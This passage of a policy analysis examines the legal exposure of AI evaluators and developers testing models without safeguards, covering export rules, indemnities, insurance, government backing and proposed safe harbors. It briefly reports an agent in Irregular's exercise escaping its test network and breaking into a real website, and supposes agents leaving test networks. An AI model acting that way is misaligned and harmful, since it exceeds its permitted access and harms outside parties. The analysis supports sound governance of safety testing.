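If an exemption covered every answer from a tested model, a developer could run a superficial test to protect its product. The proposal mostly avoids this problem because it would cover only what testers see before release, and the developer would remain responsible for the public model's answers.

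The current rules give developers less incentive to test than they appear to, though. A developer that tests thoroughly can still violate the rules if one user gets past its safeguards, and its test report may show that it knew of the danger. Testing less would avoid creating that evidence. Just Security, in its earlier analysis of model outputs, argues that agencies cannot realistically demand zero failures and should set stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies than for ordinary dual-use items. If BIS promised to treat careful testing as a reason to reduce a penalty, developers would have more reason to test well.

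### Official action up to December 2026

As of December 2026, neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have published guidance, an exception or a proposed rule for AI safety testing. BIS's guidance of 31 May concerned advanced chips and data centres, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing*. The summary of BIS's November rule on chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mentions no exception for testers. Holland & Knight notes that the rule removed an existing exception, License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which was part of the AI diffusion rule.

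BIS can act quickly. The November rule took effect on the day it was published, and the public can comment until mid-January 2027, 60 days after publication. Evaluators could ask for a testing exception in their comments, although BIS may reply that the rule is about chips.

The State Department has been more active on the ITAR, but on other subjects. In September it issued rules on uncrewed underwater vehicles and on policies toward particular countries, according to Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR*. On 1 October DDTC proposed a much larger set of changes. They would relax controls on certain grenade launchers, radar altimeters, protective eyewear and submarine equipment, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Rule on Broad Revisions to ITAR and its U.S. Munitions List*, but would not change the category for biological agents.

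According to Legal 500's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Omnibus Amendments Proposed Rule* (2026), the October proposal includes a new exemption that would let owners temporarily send foreign-made military equipment to the manufacturer or an authorized service provider for inspection, testing or repair. The exemption would not let an evaluator show a model's answers to a foreign biologist.

Another change might help evaluators a little when they write reports. DDTC wants to clarify that the ITAR do not control general descriptions of what a military item does, as long as they don't explain how it works or reveal its specifications. An evaluator might then feel safer telling foreign colleagues that a model could describe a certain kind of weapon, but the instructions the model produced would still be technical data.

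DDTC also asked the public to identify technical data that is in normal commercial use or so widely available abroad that it no longer gives a critical military advantage, according to Mondaq's *Department Of State Proposes Targeted ITAR And USML Decontrols*. Evaluators could have used this to argue that some of a model's answers shouldn't be controlled. The argument would be weakest for the answers that matter most in a test, those that go beyond what anyone can already find. Comments closed on 30 November. The changes were still proposals on that date, when the law firm Benesch described them in *ITAR Proposed Changes* (2026).

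The White House may impose limits outside the export rules. As of 13 October, it had not published its June framework for reviewing advanced models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If the framework does prevent this, UK AISI could have every export authorization it needs and still not receive the model.

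## Can contracts, indemnities and insurance carry the risk?

Contracts and insurance can cover the losses from a moderate accident, such as a break-in at one company, but probably not those from a weapons attack that injures hundreds of people. They also leave the criminal and export risks almost unchanged. For large claims, the most important contract term is the indemnity, a promise by one party to bear another's losses. An indemnity from the evaluator is usually worth little to the developer, but one from the developer may determine whether the evaluator survives a large claim financially.

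### What a testing contract divides

A testing contract first has to state what use is permitted, because developers' ordinary terms forbid customers from asking for weapons instructions. The contract can lift that ban for named people, subjects and dates. If an evaluator's employee goes beyond the test plan, the employee breaks the contract, and the evaluator may lose any protection that depends on complying with it.

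Hurel and colleagues list further terms for outside testing. The evaluator would have to pass a security assessment before getting access, destroy data afterwards and report any breach. It would also have to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours. The list includes liability waivers but gives no wording for them.

Such terms reduce the chance of harm and help settle who was at fault, but they can't undo a leak. Hurel and colleagues mention an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning the company's models open to anyone. There is no evidence that anyone misused it. If someone had, a data-handling clause could have given Anthropic a claim against the contractor but would not have recovered the copies.

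The contract may also cap what one party can claim from the other. Commercial software contracts often set the cap at the fees paid over the previous year, with a higher limit for breaches of confidentiality. But METR, for example, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and tokens. A cap based on fees would therefore be zero, and the parties would have to name a sum instead.

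A confidentiality clause does not stop a court from ordering either party to hand over documents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, discuss evaluators who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. They warn that incident reports and board minutes may become subject to compelled disclosure once the developer shares them. They recommend agreeing on legal protections before the work starts, and suggest contract templates to save drafting time.

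### Who indemnifies whom?

Outsiders can't tell whether contracts, indemnities and insurance can cover the risk, because the terms of testing agreements are mostly secret. The excerpts OpenAI has published concern confidentiality and publication, and no developer or evaluator appears to have published an indemnity clause for testing a model without safeguards.

Existing standards do little to allocate this risk. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as setting minimum conditions for access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency, none of which determines who pays an injured third party. SecureBio follows published principles that expand on AEF-1. The Frontier Model Forum asks assessors for confidentiality agreements and strict data handling,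 but its report on outside assessments does not discuss indemnities or insurance.

The closest public guide is the developers' standard terms for business customers. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to defend these customers against certain intellectual property claims. In return, customers had to cover claims arising from prohibited uses of the service. An evaluator that signed such terms unchanged could have to indemnify the developer for conduct the developer had asked it to test.

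A fairer contract would make each party liable for what it controls. The evaluator would be liable for its staff and network, up to its insurance limit, and the developer for its servers and for losses above that limit. Developers may resist covering those excess losses, since they would be paying for mistakes they could not prevent. But an evaluator cannot pay for a catastrophe whatever it signs, so without that term the victims would usually go unpaid or sue the developer directly.

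### The limits of an indemnity

An indemnity binds only the parties that signed it. If an injured outsider sues one of them and wins, that party must pay the outsider and then try to recover the money from the other.

The promise may also leave out the people who run the test. If it protects only the evaluator's "employees", a biologist working as a contractor might have to pay for her own defence. She should check that the contract covers her by name or by role.

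Courts generally refuse to enforce a promise to cover criminal fines or deliberate harm. California's Civil Code, for example, voids an indemnity for a future act if the indemnified person knows the act is unlawful when doing it. A developer can usually still promise to pay an innocent tester's legal fees, which is useful because someone who has committed no crime can still face an expensive investigation.

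An indemnity can't authorize an export, but the contract can specify who applies for licences and which staff may read the model's answers. An indemnity might let the developer recover a civil penalty caused by the evaluator's mistake, though a court could refuse to enforce it if the violation was deliberate. It would not restore lost export privileges.

Relying on the developer for protection can also threaten the evaluator's independence. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work about researchers who depend on industry resources and so feel pressure to avoid findings that could cost them future access. An evaluator that would go bankrupt without the developer's indemnity faces similar pressure, especially if the developer can withdraw the indemnity over a disputed publication. The contract should keep the indemnity in force for past work even if the parties disagree about a report.

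### Hypothetical: a $500 million claim and a $10 million policy

Suppose an evaluator has $2 million of its own and a $10 million insurance policy. A weapons protocol leaks from its server, and a court awards the victims of an attack $500 million. The insurer accepts the claim, and the developer can pay any sum.

In the first version, the evaluator has promised to indemnify the developer. If the court holds each of them liable for the whole sum, the victims will collect most of it from the developer. The developer can demand all of its money back from the evaluator, but the evaluator and its insurer have only $12 million between them. The developer therefore bears $488 million and the evaluator goes bankrupt.

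In the second version, the developer promises to indemnify the evaluator for any liability above the evaluator's insurance. The developer bears $490 million and the evaluator keeps its $2 million. Reversing the indemnity costs the developer 0.4% of the claim and keeps the evaluator in business.

The developer has much more at stake if the court holds only the evaluator liable.

| Who is liable to the victims | Who gave the indemnity | Victims receive | Developer pays | Evaluator and insurer pay |
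|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Evaluator | $500 million | $488 million | $12 million |
| Both | Developer | $500 million | $490 million | $10 million |
| Evaluator only | Evaluator | $12 million | Nothing | $12 million |
| Evaluator only | Developer | $500 million | $490 million | $10 million |

In the last case, the developer owes $490 million only because it made the promise. Its lawyers would probably insist on a cap. If the cap were $50 million, the victims would receive $62 million, including the evaluator's own $2 million, and the evaluator would still be bankrupt.

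The wording of the indemnity also affects when the developer has to pay. If the developer promised to cover the evaluator's liability, it has to pay once the evaluator owes the money. If the developer promised only to reimburse losses, it may owe nothing until the evaluator has paid the victims, which a bankrupt evaluator can't do.

The $10 million figure is also optimistic. Many professional policies count legal costs towards the limit, so a $3 million defence would leave $7 million for the victims. Many also exclude liability that the policyholder took on only by contract, which could leave an evaluator's indemnity to a developer uninsured. The limit often covers all claims in a year, so victims of a repeated error could have to share it. According to Irregular, for example, the same problem caused breaches in four developers' tests.

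### Insurance in 2025 and 2026

Even a policy that doesn't mention AI may not cover a weapons test. General liability insurance pays for bodily injury and property damage, but often excludes professional services. Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in those services, but often excludes bodily injury. If an evaluator stores a protocol poorly and a poisoning results, both policies could exclude it. Cyber insurance may pay for a data breach, but rarely covers bodily injury.

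Insurers then began to exclude AI expressly. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest applies to bodily injury and property damage. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, which would include nearly everything an AI evaluator does. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

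Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide such requests quickly and to buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit insurance cover for AI risks. Two of the paper's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which arranges AI insurance and would gain from that rule. The rule is still sensible for developers because it would show what is insured before anyone makes a claim. It would do less for evaluators, most of whom do not sell frontier models to governments.

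Some insurers sell cover for AI failures. Armilla, for instance, launched a policy in 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for companies that use or sell AI. It covers losses from AI tools that perform badly. No insurer appears to advertise a standard policy for evaluators who test models without safeguards, although an evaluator might negotiate one privately.

Large developers also have trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. If that policy paid out $300 million on the hypothetical claim, OpenAI would still have to pay $190 million itself.

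A closed test should in some ways be easier to insure than a public release, because the insurer can learn who will take part, inspect the storage and set an end date. But the insurer has no record of past claims to price from, and the worst possible loss is enormous. It could offer a modest policy that covers break-ins and investigation costs but excludes mass casualties. Such a policy would help with incidents like those of 2026, but not after a biological weapons attack.

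Evaluators also need money for premiums. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for evaluation work unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common assessment fund. Such a fund could also buy one policy for all approved evaluators, which no single developer could threaten to withdraw.

### Three forms of government backing

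Federal agencies normally can't promise an open-ended indemnity, because the Antideficiency Act stops them from committing money that Congress has not provided. Congress has made special arrangements for some catastrophic risks, and three of these arrangements are possible models for AI testing.

| Law | Who pays the victims | Limit | Does it cover model testing today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | For commercial reactors, insurers and then the whole industry | About $16 billion | No |
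| Public Law 85-804 | The government, above any insurance | No fixed limit | Possibly, under a federal contract |
| SAFETY Act | The approved seller and its insurer | The insurance the government requires | Possibly, for an approved testing service and a terrorist attack |

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operator of a large commercial reactor to carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor they own, plus a surcharge for legal costs. With more than 90 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress has committed to consider further compensation. The Energy Department separately indemnifies its own nuclear contractors with public money.

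The Act covers accidents involving nuclear material, so Congress would need a new law for AI testing. Copying the industry pool would be difficult because there are few frontier developers. If six of them had to raise $15 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion for an accident in somebody else's test. Congress could set a much lower total for testing, or have the government pay above a certain level.

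Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets authorized departments indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous" risks when this would help national defence. The government pays for losses that insurance does not cover, unless the contractor's senior managers caused them through wilful misconduct or bad faith. In 1998 the Army used this power to indemnify the maker of its anthrax vaccine.

The Commerce Department has this power, so it might be able to indemnify a company it hires to test models for national security. The contract would have to define the hazard, and a senior official would have to approve the indemnity. If the technology could qualify under the SAFETY Act, the department would also need approval from the White House budget office. A developer that lends CAISI a model under a voluntary agreement may not have a suitable contract, and a purely private test involves no federal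 contract.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits sellers' liability without providing public money. Under it, the Department of Homeland Security approves products and services meant to prevent terrorism or limit its harm. If terrorists then attack, the seller's liability cannot exceed the insurance that the department required it to buy. The department sets that amount case by case. A further approval gives the seller a version of the government contractor defence.

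An evaluator could apply today for approval of a biosecurity testing service, and the department has a category for technology still in development. The evaluator would have to show that it designed the service specifically to counter terrorism. It could plausibly show this for some weapons tests, but a developer could hardly claim the same of a general-purpose model. However, the department reads the Act as barring suits against a seller's customers, so a developer that hired an approved evaluator might also be protected.

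The protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an attack was an act of terrorism. A break-in to a website by an agent that got out of its test network would not qualify. Even after a mass killing, protection can be uncertain. MGM Resorts invoked the Act after the 2017 shooting at its Las Vegas hotel because its security contractor had approval under it. MGM settled for up to $800 million before any court had decided whether the Act applied.

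Companies may like either the SAFETY Act or a government indemnity under Public Law 85-804, but the two have opposite effects for victims. If the Department of Homeland Security had required $10 million of insurance under the SAFETY Act in the hypothetical case, the victims might recover $10 million of their $500 million. With an indemnity under Public Law 85-804, the government could pay the other $490 million.

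### Would public cover make testers careless?

A company that knows the government will pay for an accident has less reason to spend money preventing one. Government cover could also lead a developer to send a model without safeguards to a cheap evaluator with weak security, because taxpayers would bear most of the loss from a leak.

The usual reply is that the company should pay the first part of any loss and meet safety conditions. Price-Anderson does this for commercial reactors. Operators buy the first layer of insurance, and because each may have to pay for another's accident, they have a reason to watch one another. They also work under strict federal regulation, so their safety record can't be attributed to the liability rules alone.

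Indemnified Energy Department contractors have less of their own money at risk, so in 1988 Congress let the department fine them for breaking nuclear safety rules. Congress now caps a non-profit contractor's fines at the fees it earns under the contract in a year. If Congress applied the same cap to AI testing, an evaluator that charges no fee could not be fined.

Deductibles would work well for developers, because a developer that had to pay the first $100 million would have good reason to check an evaluator's storage and staff. The evaluator in the hypothetical case would respond poorly to a deductible, since it has only $2 million to lose whether an attack costs $20 million or $500 million. It already has too little financial reason to prevent the worst accidents, and public cover would not weaken that incentive much further.

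Conditions on cover would influence a small evaluator more. The government could inspect the evaluator's storage, require it to name its testers in advance and refuse to cover its next test if it broke the rules. An evaluator that depends on access to unreleased models would take that threat seriously. But the conditions would have to concern things the evaluator can control. A minor error in its records should not cancel the victims' compensation.

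## What would a statutory safe harbor protect, and at what cost?

A safe harbor prevents a claim or prosecution, while insurance and indemnities pay for a claim. No American law in force appears to provide a safe harbor for an evaluator who holds a weapons protocol that a model wrote during a test, or for the model's developer. Most measures called safe harbors protect evaluators from the developer or protect researchers who look for software flaws.

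### Three protections with one name

| Safe harbor | Who grants it | Whom it protects | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | The developer | Evaluators | The developer |
| Evaluator shield | A legislature | Evaluators and their staff | Prosecutors, regulators and injured outsiders |
| Supplier shield | A legislature | The developer that supplied the model | Prosecutors, regulators and injured outsiders |

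A company's promise not to sue doesn't affect the rights of third parties, because the developer gives up only its own claims. The two statutory shields can take away a victim's right to compensation, so a legislature needs a stronger reason to grant them.

### What a developer can promise

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to outsiders who test released models. The first is a legal promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat their research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waive any terms of use that forbid it. The second is a technical promise to make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, and to let them appeal any suspension.

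The proposal responds to a real problem, as Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. They drew on their own experience and informal talks with colleagues, which they acknowledge leaves out people whom legal uncertainty had already deterred. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to academic research on model safety.

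But the proposal would not protect the developer itself from liability. If someone steals a protocol from an evaluator and uses it, the victims can sue the developer regardless of what it promised the evaluator. The paper's abstract uses the word "indemnifying", but under the proposed commitment the company does not promise to pay damages. If a third party sues the researcher, the company promises only to make it known that the research was in good faith. Longpre and colleagues also say that their safe harbor would not cover criminal liability, and they recommend that governments deal with tests that produce illegal content, by statute if necessary.

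Their approach also suits released models better than unmitigated ones. It would protect researchers who behave well, which a court could judge afterwards, and give companies less say over who takes part. This is reasonable when testers see only what other users of the product could obtain. But a dishonest tester of an unmitigated model may already have a working protocol by the time a court finds bad faith, so a statute for such tests has to control who gets access.

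Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, promise to give some independent evaluators access, after release, to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model where one exists. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for testing models, including this version, or for publishing the findings. Evaluators lose this protection if they intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety, use their findings to make threats or ignore the company's disclosure procedure. Signatories can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the danger.

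That limit is hard to reconcile with a contract OpenAI has used, which requires the developer's written approval before publication. The Code is voluntary, although the European Commission can take a company's adherence into account when enforcing the AI Act. If a signatory sued an evaluator despite its promise, the evaluator could complain to the Commission, but it is less clear that a court would treat the promise as a defence. The Code does not bind prosecutors or injured third parties, and it does not give the developer immunity for supplying the model.

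### Security research and copyright

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy, which Longpre and colleagues quote, applies only if the researcher's sole reason for entering a computer is to test for, examine or fix a security weakness in good faith. The researcher must also work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results primarily to promote security or safety. The policy still appears to be in force.

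The Justice Department's charging policy would help an evaluator very little with a weapons protocol, because it covers computer intrusion and not weapons information. Even for intrusion, it doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a computer's owner from suing. The department can also withdraw the policy, and its manual for prosecutors gives defendants no enforceable rights. American courts sometimes protect people who relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was lawful, but a statement that prosecutors should not bring charges is a weaker assurance.

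The policy was not written for agents that leave a test network. When a model broke into a real website during Irregular's exercise, nobody was trying to find a flaw in that site so that its owner could fix it. Irregular could say it designed the exercise to avoid harm, but a prosecutor might reply that the intrusion itself was not security research. Irregular's lack of intent would be a better defence.

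Copyright law provides the other American precedent. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI systems, and the Justice Department's computer-crime section supported them. The Librarian refused in October 2024, after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over accounts and terms of service, not from section 1201. The separate exemption for security research continued, and the current exemptions last until October 2027.

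The refusal matters little for a test that a developer has arranged. The developer owns whatever rights exist in the model and has removed the safeguards itself, so the evaluator has nothing to bypass. The refusal matters more to uninvited researchers who attack a released product's safeguards, though even they may not need an exemption if they only type prompts.

### The British defence for authorised testers

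Britain has gone further for tests that might produce illegal images. The government told the House of Lords in November 2025 that developers and safety organisations "face significant legal jeopardy" when they check for this risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026 and kept the power to create a testing defence, according to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

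The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains how the defence would work. The Secretary of State makes regulations, which both houses of Parliament must approve, and then authorises particular people or organisations to test. An authorised tester has a defence to the listed offences when checking whether a technology can create child sexual abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who did not consent. The Secretary of State can attach conditions, charge fees and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The regulations can also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

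Royal Assent alone therefore gave testers no defence. They need the regulations and an authorisation first.

The developer that supplies the model needs protection too. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing, including a program or a service, for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. A prosecutor could argue that a developer "adapts" an image model for this use when it removes the filters so that a charity can test it. Acting to prevent crime is a defence, but the defendant has to prove it. The section was not yet in force in August 2026.

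The British defence would not cover weapons information. Ministers would have difficulty using their power to amend the list of offences to add section 58 of the Terrorism Act, because the memorandum justifies that power as a way to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images. A tester in London who saves a weapons protocol therefore still has to rely on a reasonable excuse. The British method still suits unmitigated models better than the American policy on security research does, because officials know who the testers are before anything dangerous exists.

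### California and Illinois

One version of California's SB 813 would have created a supplier shield. It would have let private organisations certify AI models and given a developer sued for injury or property damage a complete defence if its model was certified at the time. Legislators later reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a claimant could rebut, and then removed the presumption too. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm.

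SB 813 became law in September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January and its scheme is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating expert auditors, known as independent verification organizations.

If a protocol leaked from an evaluator's server, SB 813 would not block any lawsuit by people harmed as a result. The evaluator could tell the jury that it had followed a recognised standard, but a standard for assessing models may not cover how to store their answers. The act also defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Measuring how well an unmitigated model explains virology will often fall outside that definition.

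The companion law, AB 1405, could increase an evaluator's risk. From 2029 anyone who conducts such an audit in California must register, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that registered auditors must keep the documents supporting their results for at least 10 years. If a test of an unmitigated model is part of an audit, those documents could include the hazardous output itself, such as a weapons protocol. The evaluator would then have to store that output securely for the full period, even if its contract with the developer told it to destroy the data. The published text of AB 1405 contains rules on independence, reports and whistleblowers, but no apparent protection from lawsuits.

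Illinois considered a much stronger liability shield for suppliers. Under SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in 2026, a frontier developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" if it had published safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. The legislature does not appear to have passed the bill.

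SB 3444 might have covered the developer in the case of a stolen protocol, but only if the attack was large enough. Victims could have sued the developer for negligence over an attack that injured 90 people, but not over one that injured 200. The bill would have protected developers but not evaluators, so victims of the larger attack would have had to seek compensation from the evaluator, the organisation least able to pay.

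The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a separate Illinois bill on frontier AI, which was awaiting the governor's signature at the time, with a federal draft and the laws of California and New York. It covers developers' duties, the definition of a safety incident and penalties. Such provisions might lead to more testing, but they don't excuse a tester who holds hazardous output.

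### Drafts in Congress

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal* (2026), they had not formally introduced it at that point, and its provisions include mandatory outside audits of frontier developers and civil penalties. The draft would also create a voluntary federal testing programme and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

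Like the preemption that OpenAI requested, this would leave general negligence claims in place. State criminal laws on weapons and abuse images would also still apply, because they do not specifically regulate AI development.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft would extend existing protections for companies that share cybersecurity information. The main federal law of this kind, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects private companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats, including software vulnerabilities, in the way the act prescribes. An evaluator whose model found an unknown flaw in a banking program might therefore be able to report it without risking a lawsuit over the report. The act wouldn't cover a break-in by the model, or the sharing of a protocol for growing a pathogen, which is not cybersecurity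 information.

*The Frontier Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a later text on Trahan's website, defines "deploy" to exclude making a model available to a third party primarily for development or evaluation. Giving a model to an evaluator would therefore not by itself trigger the duties that begin with deployment. The text also excludes from one category of dangerous behaviour anything a model does in an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour. These definitions would spare a developer some regulatory duties, but they would not bar a victim's claim.

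Another federal bill would increase developers' liability. According to Mondaq's *The Trump America AI Act*, the bill would let federal and state attorneys general and private claimants sue developers for defective design and failure to warn, among other things. If Congress passed it without an exception for testing, a claimant could argue that a model version built without refusals is defective by design. The developer would have a good defense, since the test required that version, but would have to make it in court.

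### What a working statute would need

A statute for models without safeguards could combine the British method of authorising testers with a narrower version of the supplier shield that California rejected. The terms below would treat the evaluator and the developer differently because each controls different things.

| Term | Evaluator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | An approved organisation that names every tester, including contractors | Any developer that supplies an approved evaluator |
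| Protected acts | Prompting, storing, grading and reporting under a written plan | Removing safeguards, giving access and receiving results |
| Containment and records | A network check before the first run and a log of who reads each answer | A record of vetting and the ability to cut off access |
| Claims barred | Prosecution for protected acts, and damages above the required insurance | Prosecution for protected acts, and civil claims based only on the missing safeguards |
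| What forfeits protection | Knowing or reckless breach, or hiding an incident | The same, or ignoring a warning about a tester |

The statute would have to protect individuals by name or role, because each tester can commit an offence personally. A government body could approve evaluators in advance for several tests at a time, since an evaluator with a week of access cannot wait for a decision. The body would need published criteria and a deadline for decisions, or officials could keep out a critical evaluator by not answering.

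The safe harbor should cover only acts limited to text and simulated systems. Growing a pathogen, publishing a protocol or letting an agent onto the open internet can injure outsiders directly, so those activities need separate permission. For most weapons offences, immunity would only confirm that an honest tester has committed no crime. It would matter more for offences involving restricted nuclear information and abuse images, where good intentions are not always a defence. Congress would also have to say whether the approval counts as an export authorization, because BIS and DDTC could still impose civil penalties on a tester who is immune from prosecution.

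Record-keeping is difficult because evaluators want to keep their questions from the developer, while a court may later need to know who read what. The evaluator could keep a sealed access log that neither party can alter and that can be opened only after an incident. It could also keep scores and a description of each answer for 10 years, but destroy the protocol once the graders have finished or deposit it with a government body that already stores such material. AB 1405 would need an amendment to allow this in California.

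The safe harbor would give the developer narrow protection from civil claims. A claimant could not argue that supplying a model without refusals was negligent in itself, or that the test was an abnormally dangerous activity for which the developer must pay even if it was not at fault. The claimant could still argue that the developer chose an unfit evaluator, ignored suspicious requests or secured its own servers badly. Victims would lose little, because courts would probably reject most of the barred claims even without the safe harbor. The developer would know before the test that these claims were barred, and could get them dismissed more quickly after an accident.

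One party's misconduct should not remove the other parties' protection. If a biologist secretly copies a protocol, she should lose her immunity, but her employer should keep its protection if it screened her and restricted copying as the statute required. A clerical error in a log should lead to a deadline for correction or a small fine, because testers who could lose protection over any mistake would still have to plan as though they had none.

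Congress would also have to override some state law expressly. A federal promise not to prosecute does not bind a district attorney in Texas, and a claimant could avoid a federal limit on damages by bringing the same claim under state law. The override should cover only protected acts, so that a state could still prosecute a tester who sells a protocol. The override would have no effect abroad, so a British evaluator would need its own government's authorisation for work in London.

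### Would protected companies take less care?

Liability gives a company an incentive to prevent accidents. A shield from liability can weaken or remove that incentive, depending on how much the company could have lost without the shield.

Suppose a $200,000 security system would reduce the chance of a $500 million leak by one in a thousand. It would prevent $500,000 of harm on average, so it is worth buying. A developer that is liable for the full $500 million and able to pay it has a financial reason to buy the system. An evaluator with $2 million in assets can lose only that amount, so the system would save it $2,000 on average. The evaluator would not buy the system to avoid liability, even without a safe harbor.

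Protecting the evaluator from very large claims therefore weakens deterrence little, while fully protecting the developer would weaken it a great deal. This is the main reason to limit the supplier shield to claims about the missing safeguards. The developer could still be liable for choosing an evaluator carelessly, so it would still have a reason to check the evaluator's storage and staff.

The statute could make the security system a condition of approving an evaluator, much as a government could make it a condition of insurance cover. That works only if the inspectors are competent, and rules can become outdated. A company that fears a negligence claim has to respond to a new danger even if no regulation mentions it, but a company that only has to follow set rules can stop once it has met them. Removing protection for reckless conduct would help with the worst cases, such as an evaluator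 that continues a test after seeing an agent leave its network.

### Who would pay the victims?

If a statute caps the evaluator's liability at its $10 million of insurance and the developer was not careless, the victims of a $500 million attack recover 2% of their losses. Without the cap they would recover only slightly more, because the evaluator has just $2 million beyond its insurance. But the statute would bar victims from recovering more from the evaluator even if it had the money, and this would benefit the organisations that created the risk.

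American vaccine law has two programmes for compensating people whose right to sue is limited. Since 1988, the first has paid people injured by common vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. It is funded by a tax on each dose, and claimants must generally apply to it before they can sue a manufacturer. The second comes from the PREP Act of 2005, which gives makers of emergency medical products broader immunity, except for wilful misconduct, and provides a separate fund for people with serious injuries. That fund has paid only a small fraction of the thousands of claims over COVID-19 products. To compensate people harmed by legally protected AI testing, Congress would have to copy the first programme's accessible procedure as well as its immunity.

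A fund for AI testing would also need public money. If six developers each contributed $5 million a year, the fund would take almost 17 years to reach $500 million, and an attack might happen in the second year. The government could cover any shortfall and recover the money from later contributions. Without that guarantee, Congress should leave victims' claims intact and limit the statute to protection from prosecutions, regulatory penalties and lawsuits by the developer. This narrower protection would still remove most of what an honest evaluator's employees fear personally.

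### Who would benefit most?

Large developers can afford lobbyists and would help write the safe harbor's conditions. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) calls the Great American AI Act "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". The consumer group objects to the override of state laws, not to a shield for testers. But the same worry applies to a safe harbor, because a company that lobbies for protection for tests could also get its products covered.

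When SB 813 still contained the complete defence, it would have let a developer use a private body's certification of its model to defend against claims by people injured by the released product. A testing statute can avoid this by ending the protection when the model leaves the closed test. If an evaluator obtains a protocol during testing and a member of the public later gets the same one from the released model, the earlier test alone should not give the developer immunity.

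Approval could also favour established evaluators that have lawyers and good relations with the developers. Longpre and colleagues describe a similar problem in companies' own access programmes, where researchers believed that knowing an employee improved their chances of getting access. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, as would a cheaper route to approval for small groups that work on the developer's premises and store nothing themselves. SB 813 has a useful rule on independence, which lets a designated auditor accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses but bars payment that depends on the result.

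An expiry date would give Congress a reason to review the evidence. After five years, for example, it could check how many tests had used the protection, how many incidents evaluators had reported, and whether developers had supplied models they previously withheld. If developers were still withholding models, legal risk was probably not their main reason, and Congress could let the protection expire.

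## Does testing by or inside government remove the exposure?

Government testing protects the officials who run a test much better than it protects the developer that supplies the model. It helps most with nuclear weapons information, which private testers have almost no lawful way to handle. But the developer can still be sued, and victims have more reason to sue it if the government is immune. A test by a foreign government such as Britain's also raises export questions that a test by an American agency can avoid.

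### How government bodies test

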